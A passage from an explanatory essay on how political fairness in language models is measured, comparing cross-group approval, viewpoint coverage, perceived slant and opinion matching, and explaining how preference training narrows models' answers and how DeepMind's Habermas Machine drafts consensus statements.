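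A more specific objection is that approval doesn't measure accuracy. The political scientist Andrew Hall, who has also used people's judgements to measure political slant, acknowledges in an article from Stanford's business school that answers people find neutral may be wrong and that correct ones may not seem neutral. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) quotes Anthropic's aim for Claude to be "rightly seen as fair and trustworthy by people across the political ...". Approval ratings can show whether people see a chatbot as fair, but not whether that judgement is correct.

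Stray and colleagues reply that they chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, and avoided purely factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. They also think most real controversies mix the two. They expect approval to push answers towards accuracy, because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side and to weak arguments from their own.

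They present this last claim as a hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt it. People can object only to errors they notice, so a misconception that both sides share would not lower an answer's approval. A true statement that embarrasses one side could lower approval as much as a false one.

Wikipedia's neutrality policy shows how hard it is to avoid the question of truth. Stray describes maximum equal approval as a numerical version of this policy, under which editors should write articles that all the main parties to a dispute would accept as a fair account of their views. But editors should also represent views "proportionately", rely on reliable sources, and not present fringe theories as if they had "equal validity".

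Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia who drafted an early version of its neutrality policy, attacks these provisions in *Revive the original neutrality policy*. He argues that an article shouldn't take sides even if one side dominates academia and the mainstream media. Maximum equal approval is closer to his position than to the current policy, because it lets readers decide what is fair without separately testing the sources.

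A cross-group approval score needs a rule for which groups count, since few people would want a hedged answer about the shape of the earth. Stray would let the answer depend on context. A chatbot could normally just say that the earth is round, but it should include the best arguments for a flat earth when talking to someone who believes the earth is flat. If an important policy ever depended on the question, perhaps everyone should see those arguments.

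Stray and colleagues address the concern that this would spread dangerous ideas. They argue that an idea with enough supporters to cause a real controversy is no longer fringe, and that factions shut out of democratic debate are likely to attack democracy. They make an exception for cases such as incitement to imminent violence.

The objection about power is that treating two sides equally favors whichever is already stronger. *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026), a paper on information retrieval, the field behind search engines, criticizes research that checks whether a system represents left and right equally. It calls such research a "glaring misapplication" of fairness and suggests that this work serves more to protect systems from accusations of bias than to advance social justice.

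Stray and colleagues take this objection seriously but think it seldom defeats their standard. Besides the protection that equal weight gives minorities, they argue that openly favoring one side, even the weaker one, would drive the other away and leave the two without a common source of information. They also note that people often disagree about which side has more power, so a rule favoring the weaker side would start another argument.

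The point about minorities holds only when the weaker side is also the smaller one. In a dispute between a few large employers and their many workers, equal approval would give each employer far more influence than each worker. The sides in PARETO also do not correspond to the people a policy affects. For example, transgender athletes are a tiny fraction of the people with views about them, so an answer could win high approval from both sides even if nearly all transgender athletes disliked it. Stray and colleagues accept that it may sometimes be right to give one side's approval more weight, but they do not specify when.

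## Viewpoint coverage and perceived slant on the same questions

PARETO measured approval but not opinion matching, so it can't show directly whether the two kinds of score rank real models differently. The closest published comparison uses two related measures, viewpoint coverage and how politically slanted Americans think the answers are, on the same models and questions. Models with higher coverage tended to look more slanted, but there were only seven models, and one of them accounts for most of the pattern.

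### Who feels represented

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured viewpoint coverage with a test called OvertonBench. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Of the test's 60 questions, 15 are political and come from Model Slant, the study that supplies the slant scores. The other 45 come from PRISM, a collection of questions written by people around the world, and cover subjects such as family, work and religion. One of them is "Is piracy theft?"

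Each participant answered three questions. For each one, they wrote a short statement of their own view, rated answers from eight models, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. The rating question was "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?", on a scale from 1 to 5.

A clustering method adapted from Polis groups participants by their votes, and each group counts as one viewpoint. The number of viewpoints ranges from three on trans rights to 19 on firing government workers. On average, participants approved of 85% of the statements they voted on from their own group and 49% of those from other groups. The groups therefore reflect real disagreements, though they overlap.

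An answer covers a viewpoint if the people who hold that viewpoint give the answer an average rating of at least 4. On gun control, for example, participants held six viewpoints. The answer from OpenAI's o4-mini covered two: that gun laws should be stricter to reduce violence (61% of participants), and a mixed view that accepted regulation but affirmed the right to bear arms (5%). Its coverage was therefore 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting each viewpoint by its share of participants gives a score of about 0.66. The other seven models' answers covered none of the viewpoints.

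A model's overall score is its average coverage. Over all 60 questions, this ranged from 0.35 for Google's Gemma 3 to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. Even if a viewpoint counted as covered whenever any of the eight models covered it, the average would be only 0.69.

Counting all viewpoints equally gives very small groups a lot of influence. About 60 people answered each question, and the political questions averaged 9.6 viewpoints, so a viewpoint had about six holders on average, though some had only one. On gay conversion therapy, o4-mini covered five of 13 viewpoints and Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered two, for scores of 0.38 and 0.15. But when viewpoints are weighted by their number of holders, the scores are 0.87 and 0.82, which implies that o4-mini's five viewpoints had only about three more holders in total than Claude's two.

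Weighting solves this problem but rewards siding with the majority. Answers that satisfied only the largest group on each question would have a weighted score of 0.52, higher than the scores of seven of the eight models.

### Which answer looks more biased

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall ran Model Slant, which collected 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 Americans, covering 24 models and 30 political topics (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). Raters compared two answers without knowing which models had written them. According to Grimmer in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, they said which answer was more biased, or that both or neither were biased, and in which direction.

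Negative scores mean a perceived slant towards Democrats, and 0 means no slant on average. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17. Raters saw its answers as slanted towards Democrats on 27 topics and as unslanted on three. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02. Raters saw its answers as slanted towards Democrats on six topics, towards Republicans on three, and as unslanted on 21.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that raters saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats still saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's. One answer that raters saw as left-leaning, from an Alibaba model, argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence.

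The researchers also instructed models to be neutral. The new answers used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often, and raters, particularly Republicans, saw less slant in them. Harrison describes a neutral answer from a Google model that gave strong arguments for and against the death penalty.

Hall reports in *AI’s Political Architecture* that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers much higher in quality than slanted ones, even those slanted towards their own party. PARETO instead found a slight preference for one's own side. The results may differ because Model Slant relied on raters to decide which answers were slanted, and people who find an answer poor may be quicker to call it biased.

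### Seven models and fifteen questions

Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared the two measures for the seven models and 15 questions that appear in both studies. The correlation between coverage and neutrality, meaning a slant score closer to 0, was negative by all three of the usual measures:

- Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, was −0.41.
- Spearman's, which uses only the models' ranks, was −0.32.
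- Kendall's, which compares the order of each pair of models, was −0.24.

The seven models make 21 pairs, and a Kendall correlation of −0.24 means that coverage and neutrality put 13 pairs in opposite orders and eight in the same order. The clearest disagreement is over o4-mini, which had the highest coverage but was the second most slanted model on Model Slant's leaderboard.

Seven models are far too few to establish a relation. The usual 95% interval for a Pearson correlation of −0.41 with seven points runs from about −0.89 to 0.50, so the data are compatible with a strong negative relation, no relation, or a fairly strong positive one. If the two orders were unrelated, there would still be about a 28% chance that they disagreed on at least 13 of the 21 pairs of models.

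The published figures also allow a rough check of how much depends on o4-mini. Assuming it ranks about as high for slant on the 15 shared questions as on all 30, at most one of the other six models is more slanted. Since o4-mini also leads on coverage, the two measures must rank it and at least five of those six models in opposite orders. Among the 15 pairs that don't include o4-mini, seven or eight are in opposite orders, about what chance would produce. Of the seven models, only o4-mini had coverage on these questions that differed significantly from the average.

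*Coordinates of Capability* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate language models, cites the negative correlation as "proving" that covering many viewpoints isn't the same as giving safe, centrist answers. But this difference follows from the definitions, since a vague answer that leans neither way and satisfies nobody has no slant and no coverage.

Some later results fit the pattern. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict how people would rate three newer models on the political questions. Grok 4 had the second-highest coverage, 0.35, behind o4-mini, and Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest, 0.19. When Hall and his co-authors repeated Model Slant in late summer 2025, Grok was the most slanted of the major models and Gemini the least.

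These results add little, however. The Gemini model in Hall's repeat can't have been Gemini 3 Pro, which came out that November, and the predicted ratings are unreliable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest predicted coverage of the original eight models but the second lowest in the human ratings. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report an average rank correlation of 0.88 between predicted and human scores, but they replaced only one model's human ratings with predictions at a time and kept the human ratings for the other seven. When all eight models are ranked by predicted score, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26.

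### How an answer could gain coverage and look slanted

If the pattern is real, the threshold of 4 could partly explain it. Suppose a question has three equally common viewpoints. A cautious answer that all three groups rate at 3.5 has a coverage of 0 and probably looks neutral. An answer that argues for one viewpoint might get 4.5 from people who hold it and 1.5 from everyone else. Its coverage is 0.33, although its average rating is lower (2.5) and it looks much more slanted.

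Setting the threshold at 4 doesn't by itself explain o4-mini's lead, because the model stayed first on the political questions at every threshold from 3.6 to 4. But an answer that strongly pleases one group would pass any of these thresholds.

Real answers can gain coverage by representing only one viewpoint. On a question about carbon emissions, o4-mini covered only the view in favor of regulation, which about 80% of participants held. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick covered only the view that policy should balance emissions against the economy, which about 5% held. Each covered one of four viewpoints, so both scored 0.25.

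Since the largest group favored regulation on both carbon emissions and guns, a model that represented it well could easily look left-leaning. On the political questions, o4-mini also had the highest weighted coverage, at 0.54, while Llama 3.3 had the second-highest, at 0.40. It was therefore better than the other models at representing large groups as well as small ones.

An answer can also include several viewpoints and still favor one of them. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) examined eight models' answers on 28 contested topics, using a professional debater's lists of arguments for and against. They measured which arguments each model included, which it kept when the answer had to be short, and how many words it gave each one. By all three measures, every model favored socially libertarian and economically left-wing arguments.

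A reader whose view gets a sentence near the end might feel represented but still see the answer as biased. Coverage and slant could then rise together without any model leaving out the other side. But Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan analysed the text of the answers, not readers' reactions, and didn't include o4-mini. Nobody has tested which of these explanations, if any, accounts for o4-mini's scores.

### Coverage is not opinion matching, and low slant is not approval

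The comparison measures neither opinion matching nor cross-group approval, so it can't show whether the two rank real models differently. Coverage depends on what each reply contains, while opinion matching depends on how often a model gives each answer. If there are two equal camps whose members feel represented only when a reply includes their view, each reply from the matching model covers one of the two viewpoints, so its coverage is 0.5. The one-sided model also gets 0.5, although it matches public opinion much less well. A balanced answer that both camps feel represented by gets 1. In this example, coverage puts the balanced answer ahead of the matching model, much as a lowest-first approval score would.

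Perceived slant also differs from approval. Stray and colleagues point out that a refusal to answer may have no slant and still not win approval. Opposite slants on different topics can also cancel out in a model's average, as Grok's did in PARETO.

The case shows that a developer still has to check whether people feel represented, even when a model's perceived slant is low. Anyone choosing among these seven models for political questions would have had to decide whether o4-mini's high coverage was worth its perceived slant. That is true of o4-mini whether or not the correlation would hold in a larger sample.

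Developers may not have to choose between high viewpoint coverage and low perceived slant. Instructing a model to be neutral reduced its perceived slant. Coverage could also rise if the resulting answers argue both sides well, as the Google model's answer on the death penalty did, but it could fall if they only add words like "complex". Model Slant didn't measure coverage, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues didn't test answers written under that instruction.

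### A different order on different questions

The order of the models by coverage changes almost completely between the political questions and the rest. These are the scores from Poole-Dayan and colleagues, adjusted for differences between questions:

| Model | 15 political questions | 45 other questions | All 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.358 | 0.395 | 0.393 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.309 | 0.433 | 0.404 |
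| Llama 3.3 | 0.289 | 0.433 | 0.397 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.282 | 0.367 | 0.350 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.268 | 0.442 | 0.397 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.261 | 0.427 | 0.384 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.226 | 0.445 | 0.387 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.219 | 0.492 | 0.417 |

The best model on the political questions, o4-mini, is second to last on the others, while DeepSeek V3 goes from last to first. Among the seven models in the slant comparison, 14 of the 21 pairs change order from one set of questions to the other. Coverage and neutrality rank 13 pairs in opposite orders on the political questions, so changing the questions reorders these models about as much as changing the measure does.

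Many of the differences between models are small enough to be noise, so some of the changes in order mean little. But o4-mini was significantly above average on the political questions and significantly below it on the others, and DeepSeek V3 was the reverse. Scores are higher on the non-political questions partly because people's votes formed fewer groups there, 7.1 per question on average. The number of groups doesn't explain why the order changed, since every model was scored against the same groups.

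The overall ranking depends heavily on the mix of questions. DeepSeek V3 comes first across all 60 questions because three quarters of them aren't political. A developer who used the overall ranking to choose a model for political questions would have picked the one with the lowest coverage on them.

### Viewpoints that other readers dislike

Stray and colleagues object that OvertonBench's score never falls when an answer adds a viewpoint, even if the addition lowers approval or readability. Suppose an answer represents two of three groups and 70% of each group approve of it. Adding the third group's view raises coverage from 0.67 to 1. If the addition offends one of the first two groups and that group's approval drops to 40%, the lowest approval rate among the three groups is at most 40%.

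The objection applies fully to coverage defined as the share of reasonable viewpoints that an answer contains. It applies only partly to OvertonBench, which relies on people's ratings and counts a group's viewpoint as covered if the group rates the answer at least 4. If adding the opposing case lowers a group's rating from 4.2 to 3.8, the answer no longer covers that group's viewpoint, and coverage falls unless the addition raises another group's rating to 4. But a drop from 4.9 to 4.1 doesn't change the score, because both ratings are above the threshold.

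*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* warns that a diverse response can still contain viewpoints that the relevant population doesn't support. OvertonBench gives no credit for these viewpoints, because its own come from participants' votes, but it doesn't directly penalize them either.

How much this matters depends on whether people can feel represented by an answer they disapprove of. Stray and colleagues asked participants about both approval and the inclusion of their own view, and the two ratings were strongly correlated. However, their balanced answers presented only two sides. An answer covering all 17 viewpoints that OvertonBench found on defunding the police would give every reader many more positions to object to.

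## The same models before and after training on human preferences

Models from different companies differ in size, data and training, so comparing them can't show what caused a difference in scores. Comparing one model at two stages of training is more informative. A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further, usually on example answers first and then on people's judgments of which answers are better.

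Training on human preferences rewards what raters like, so one might expect it to raise approval and lower opinion matching. Most of the evidence shows worse matching after this training on questions that divide people, at least when models give their own answers. There is much less evidence on approval, and nobody seems to have measured approval in opposing camps for the same model before and after the training.

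### Base and tuned models on OpinionQA

Santurkar and colleagues reported the loss in 2023 after testing four base models and five that OpenAI or AI21 Labs had tuned. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.792 against the opinions of political moderates. The tuned text-davinci-003, which usually put more than 99% of its probability on one option, scored 0.705. All four tuned OpenAI models matched every ideological group less well than davinci did. AI21's tuned model lost much less. It scored 0.804 with moderates, against 0.810 for its base model j1-grande, and matched very liberal people slightly better than j1-grande did.

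Between davinci and text-davinci-003, the score fell about twice as much for very conservative people (0.11) as for liberals (0.05), so the answers had shifted towards some groups as well as becoming less varied. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 almost always gave the most common view among liberals and moderates, including 99% approval of Joe Biden. The groups that OpenAI's tuned models matched best were liberal, educated and well-off, much like the raters OpenAI had described in an earlier paper. The raters' views may explain the match, but this is a guess because the data behind the commercial models weren't public.

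A high score doesn't prove that a base model has captured public opinion. Ada, the smallest base model in the test, matched moderates best, with a score of 0.822. An even spread of answers would score 0.8 on the earlier made-up question about trust in an institution, so a weak model that answers almost at random can outscore a better one that concentrates its answers on a single option.

### Questions that unite people and questions that divide them

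*SimBench* covers many more kinds of question. Its 20 datasets include opinion polls, personality questionnaires, moral dilemmas, choices between gambles, ratings of jokes and general-knowledge quizzes, with participants from more than 130 countries. Each test describes the people who answered a question and compares the model's distribution over the options with theirs. The score is

100 × (1 − TV(people, model) / TV(people, even spread))

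where TV is total variation distance. A perfect match scores 100, an even spread over the options scores 0, and anything worse is negative. If people split 80–20, a model that always gives the majority's answer is 0.2 away from them and an even spread is 0.3 away, so the model scores 33. If people split 60–40, the distances are 0.4 and 0.1, and the same model scores −300. In practice, the benchmark divides by the average distance for the whole dataset, which makes such penalties less extreme and avoids dividing by zero when people split evenly.

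The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. The study compared 13 base models with their tuned versions and sorted the questions by the entropy of people's answers, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the answers are spread evenly over the options. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points where people mostly agreed. The gain shrank steadily as entropy rose, and above about 0.8, tuning lowered the score on average. With two options, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76–24.

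Entropy doesn't measure polarization, however. A public with half its members at each end of a five-point scale has an entropy of only 0.43, because three options get no answers, while the earlier example with a peak in the middle has 0.91. *SimBench* therefore shows that tuning hurts where answers are spread out, but it doesn't isolate questions with two distant camps.

The study also estimated that less varied answers lowered tuned models' scores by about 1.7 points, while everything else about tuning raised them by 6.5, for a net gain of 4.7. The 6.5-point gain probably reflects better instruction-following, but it also includes a change of method. *SimBench* took the base models' distributions from token probabilities and asked the tuned models to state percentages. When it used token probabilities for tuned models too, they did much worse, often scoring far below 0. The main comparison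 therefore probably understates how much tuning distorts the answers a model gives for itself.

Scores for the OLMo-2 models, whose developers released a version from each stage of training, help to separate the method from the training:

| Stage | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.6 | 13.8 | 15.9 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −11.4 | −20.5 | 11.3 |
| After preference training | −19.6 | 9.4 | 19.8 |
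| Final model | −21.4 | 9.6 | 18.3 |

The column headings give the number of parameters in billions. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example answers. The preference training here was direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers with one marked as better. All three tuned versions stated percentages, so the method changes only between the first two rows. Preference training then helped the two larger models and hurt the smallest. If preference training does reduce opinion matching, the loss may not appear in the percentages a model states.

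### Asking both versions the same way

Grief-Albert and colleagues avoided the change of method by having base and tuned models answer Pew's economic questions in free text. Their six models are three pairs. Converting their average Wasserstein distances to the OpinionQA score gives:

| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.85 | 0.79 |

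Two of the tuned models scored worse than an even spread of answers would have (0.81), and the third equaled it. These averages cover the general public and six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants, and the base models also came closer than the tuned models in each group. Raising the tuned models' temperature to 1.5 didn't fix the problem. Their replies still had 8 to 14 times as much overlap in word pairs as the base models' replies.

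Training on preferences causes only part of the loss. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told models to answer at random in set proportions, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. For OLMo-2, the average total variation distance from the target was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The distance also rose from 0.20 to 0.45 between a Mistral base model and a version whose developers describe only supervised fine-tuning.

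Two further tests by Jang and colleagues suggest that assistant training, rather than additional training in general, causes the loss. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions more tokens, but not on instructions, did as well as the base model. They also scaled the weight changes from OLMo-2's supervised fine-tuning. The distance rose from 0.24 with none of the change to 0.32 with all of it, and to 0.41 with 1.25 times the change.

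The training stage that removes the most variety seems to depend on the recipe. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that the Think line of models lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning, while the Instruct line lost it in DPO. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured the share of factual questions on which ten sampled answers all said much the same thing. The share rose from 1.0% for the base version of Qwen3 14B to 28.5% for the tuned one, but was only 0.5% for a Llama model tuned with the Tulu 3 recipe. Neither study measured opinions, so they don't show how far training moves a model's opinions from the public's.

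### How rewards change the answers

The usual theory of preference training explains why variety falls. Training seeks the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model:

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log[p(y)/b(y)]

Here b(y) and p(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after training, r(y) is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so r(y) − β log[p(y)/b(y)] must be the same for every answer. Solving for p(y) gives

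p(y) ∝ b(y) exp(r(y)/β)

An answer's tuned probability is thus its base probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1. (Some papers, including Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, use β for the inverse, so a large β there means a weak penalty.)

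Suppose a base model gives side A's answer 45% of the time, side B's answer 45% and a compromise 10%. Raters are evenly split between the sides, and all of them approve of their own side's answer but not the other's. If 80% of each side also approve of the compromise, the approval rates are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. With these as rewards and β at 0.1, the factors are e⁵, e⁵ and e⁸, and the tuned model gives the three answers about 15%, 15% and 69% of the time.

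In the second case, 55% of raters are on side A and only half of each side accept the compromise. The rewards are 0.55 for side A's answer, 0.45 for side B's and 0.5 for the compromise, and their shares become about 67%, 24% and 9%. The table compares the two cases, assuming that the public splits like the raters and that the compromise lies halfway between the sides. Approval is the less satisfied side's average approval of the model's answers.

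| | Side A | Compromise | Side B | Wasserstein score | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly split raters, before | 45% | 10% | 45% | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| Evenly split raters, after | 15% | 69% | 15% | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 55–45 raters, before | 45% | 10% | 45% | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 55–45 raters, after | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.84 | 0.29 |

When raters are evenly split, the tuned model matches opinion less well than the untuned model but wins more approval from both camps, so the two scores rank the models in opposite orders. When raters split 55–45, training lowers both scores. Average approval across all raters, which training rewards, rises only from 0.50 to 0.52. With β lowered to 0.01, the model would give side A's answer 99.8% of the time, similar to text-davinci-003, which tends to choose one option.

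Ordinary preference training therefore doesn't optimize for cross-group approval. If the reward in the second case were instead each answer's approval in the less satisfied camp, both one-sided answers would score 0 and the compromise would score 0.5. Under the same formula, the model would then give the compromise 94% of the time.

### What pairwise choices leave out

Most preference training does not measure even pooled approval. Raters usually see two answers and pick the better one, so the data record which answer they prefer but not whether they would accept either. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard method, turns these choices into rewards by setting the difference between two answers' rewards to the log odds that a rater picks one over the other.

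This can greatly amplify majorities. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, 80% of raters prefer one answer to another. At a β of 0.1, training raises those 4-to-1 odds to the tenth power, so a model that initially gave both answers equally often now gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. By the same calculation, a 55–45 split becomes about 88–12.

Preference training can also fail to favor a compromise that both sides would accept. Suppose every rater ranks their own side's answer first, the compromise second and the other side's answer last. If the sides are equal in size, raters split 50–50 on each pair of answers. All three answers then get the same reward, so the model still gives each side's answer 45% of the time and the compromise 10%, even if everybody would have approved of the compromise. If 55% of raters are on side A, the rewards are fitted to all three comparisons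 and β is 0.1, the model gives side A's answer about 89% of the time, side B's 6% and the compromise 5%.

Real raters are less predictable, which could help the compromise. Suppose the sides are equal again, and raters choose their own side's answer over the compromise 60% of the time and the compromise over the opposing side's answer 90% of the time. The compromise then wins 65% of its comparisons with either side's answer, and its share rises from 10% to about 98%.

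PARETO's ratings suggest that balanced answers could benefit in this way. Both sides rated balanced answers only slightly below answers that took their own side, and far above answers that took the other side. But the study collected ratings of single answers, not choices between two.

### Several views in one answer

Tuned models seem to give more balanced answers. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions. They took five replies to each question from each model and had GPT-4 sort them into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model mostly answered "yes" or "no". The chat model answered "both" far more often, and its five replies to a question were more likely to take the same position.

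The average reply grew from 37 words to 412, and the vocabulary overlap between replies to the same question doubled, from 0.17 to 0.36. Length can't fully explain the increase in overlap. Longer replies can share more words because they contain more, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies averaged 98 words and overlapped even more (0.45).

Lake and colleagues argue that training keeps most of the useful variety but moves it into single replies. On a second set of 50 open-ended questions, they looked for material in the base model's replies that was missing from the chat model's. When a base reply contained a lot of this material, GPT-4 usually rated the reply unhelpful. They describe the change as a shift from distributional pluralism, the ideal behind opinion matching, towards viewpoint coverage.

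This could produce the reversal. A base model that answers "yes" and "no" about equally often resembles the matching model, while a chat model that always sets out both sides gives balanced answers. The form of the question also matters, because a tuned model that can write a balanced reply still has to pick a letter on a survey. On OpinionQA, tuned models rarely refused to choose.

This argument has several gaps. Some of the questions were factual, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, so an answer of "both" could be false balance. GPT-4 judged the replies, and nobody asked people on either side whether they approved of them.

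Even if people had rated the answers, the chat model would probably have scored higher for reasons unrelated to balance. GPT-4 rated the chat model's answers to the controversial questions 4.78 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 2.21 for the base model's. A fair test of approval would need base-model replies that are as readable and informative as the chat model's but take one side at a time.

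### GPT-5 and other recent models

Models trained on human preferences can score well on opinion-matching tests, which seems to contradict the claim that they match opinion badly. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, GPT-5 scored highest of eight tuned models, averaging 0.862 on 144 World Values Survey questions in 66 countries. Most of the newer models scored nearly as high, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Aya 23 scored lower.

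But the study included no base models, so it can't show how training affected GPT-5. The models also saw five examples of the format and then stated percentages, instead of answering the questions themselves. The score shows that GPT-5 can describe the spread of opinion fairly well, but not that its own answers would vary in the same way.

The figure is also hard to compare with scores from other surveys. Olmo 3 7B, a small base model, reached the same 0.86 on Pew's economic questions by answering them in free text, but the questions and populations differed.

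Other recent evidence suggests that the gap between base and tuned models is growing. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested how well models predict people's responses in psychology experiments, using data from 208,021 participants. Tuned models predicted the responses less well than their base versions in almost every comparison. The average gap for the Qwen family grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. These effects are small, and most of the experiments weren't about political opinions.

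Binz and colleagues also found that reduced randomness can't be the whole explanation. If tuning only made a model's most likely response more likely, that response would match people's as often as before, but it matched less often. Further training doesn't have to make models less human-like, though. A Llama model trained on people's choices in earlier experiments became better at predicting behavior in new ones.

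Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, used recent tuned models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families to simulate real people from Chile, France and Brazil. The models chose between the same pairs of policies as those people. In the main comparisons, the simulated people's preferences varied only 0.4–10.5% as much as the real people's. The study did not include base versions of the models, so it cannot show how much of this reduced variation came from tuning.

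Grief-Albert and colleagues note that outside researchers can't repeat the before-and-after comparison on the most capable models, because the developers don't release the base versions.

### Choosing the mix of answers in training

Developers can change the training to keep more variety in the model's answers. The usual penalty both keeps the model close to the base model and keeps its answers varied. Slocum and colleagues control each effect with its own setting. With the variety setting at 1 and no influence from the base model, 80–20 preferences among raters produce 80–20 answers. Such a model would match its raters, who may not resemble the public.

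Slocum and colleagues got the best results between this setting and ordinary training, because answers became worse when they pushed variety too far. One possible reason is that some disagreement among raters is error. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the study's preference data, and a model that reproduced every disagreement would also reproduce the mistakes.

Dierking and colleagues instead let the developer set a target share for each view. They prove that the best shares are then a weighted geometric average of the target and what ordinary training would produce, rescaled to total 100%. In the example with 55–45 raters, ordinary training gives shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the target is the base model's 45%, 45% and 10%, and the two are weighted equally, the result is about 56%, 34% and 10%. In a first test on two settings, a practical version of the method moved a model's answers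 closer to the target while still raising its reward.

A developer could choose a target that gives most of the weight to a compromise both sides accept, rather than taking the target from an opinion poll. The same method would then favor approval over opinion matching.

Either approach would also have to preserve the model's ability to express views that its training didn't favor. In other experiments, Dierking and colleagues trained models on one side of six cultural disagreements, such as whether individual freedom or the group should come first. After enough training, the models chose the favored side's answer even when told to choose the other. They could often still argue for the other side in their own words, but that ability also declined with more training, which would make it hard for them to write a balanced answer.

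Dierking and colleagues gave one model a little extra training in recognizing which answer belonged to which side, and this restored much of what it had lost. The model then followed instructions to take either side on more than 90% of new questions, up from almost none. When nobody told it which side to take, it still mostly gave the answer it had been trained to favor.

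## Models built to write statements that opposing groups accept

Ordinary preference training rewards answers that raters prefer, regardless of which group they belong to. A few systems have the narrower aim of writing a single statement that people who disagree can all accept. The best-known come from Google DeepMind, which tested them on small groups of people in the United Kingdom.

### An early system from 2022

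Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built the first of these systems on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that is now long outdated. It worked as follows:

1. Four or five people each wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the speed limit on roads.
2. Chinchilla read all the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements. The researchers had already fine-tuned it on statements that earlier participants considered well written.
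3. A reward model read one person's opinion at a time and predicted how much that person would agree with each candidate.
4. The system averaged the predictions for each candidate and showed the group the one with the highest average.

Bakker and colleagues could also give more weight to the least satisfied members by replacing the average with one of the other *p*-means described earlier, applied to individuals instead of camps. The choice of *p*-mean made no reliable difference to the average or lowest rating that people gave.

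The training and tests involved 3,211 people in 746 groups. Groups preferred the system's statements to those of an ordinary prompted Chinchilla more than 70% of the time. About half the questions divided the group at the start. On 40.8% of those, at least one of the system's statements got "somewhat agree" or better from everyone in the group.

The statements depended on what the group had written, and were not just sensible, well-written text that would have pleased any group. The researchers tested this by secretly leaving some members' opinions out of the model's input. Those members agreed with the resulting statements less than the others did, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, but rated their quality about the same.

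### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) replaced the average with a vote and added a round of criticism. They called the new system the Habermas Machine, after the theorist Jürgen Habermas.

Chinchilla again writes 16 candidates from the members' opinions, but the reward model's predictions are now used to rank them for each member. The Schulze method, a voting rule, combines these rankings. A candidate that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote wins, and if none does, the method resolves any cycle. The system repeats this simulated election to produce several statements. The members then rank those statements themselves, and the Schulze method picks the group's winner.

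Next, each member privately writes a critique of the winning statement. The system uses the opinions, the winning statement and the critiques to write new candidates, which go through the same process. Finally, the members choose between the original winner and the revised one. The procedure takes about 15 minutes per question.

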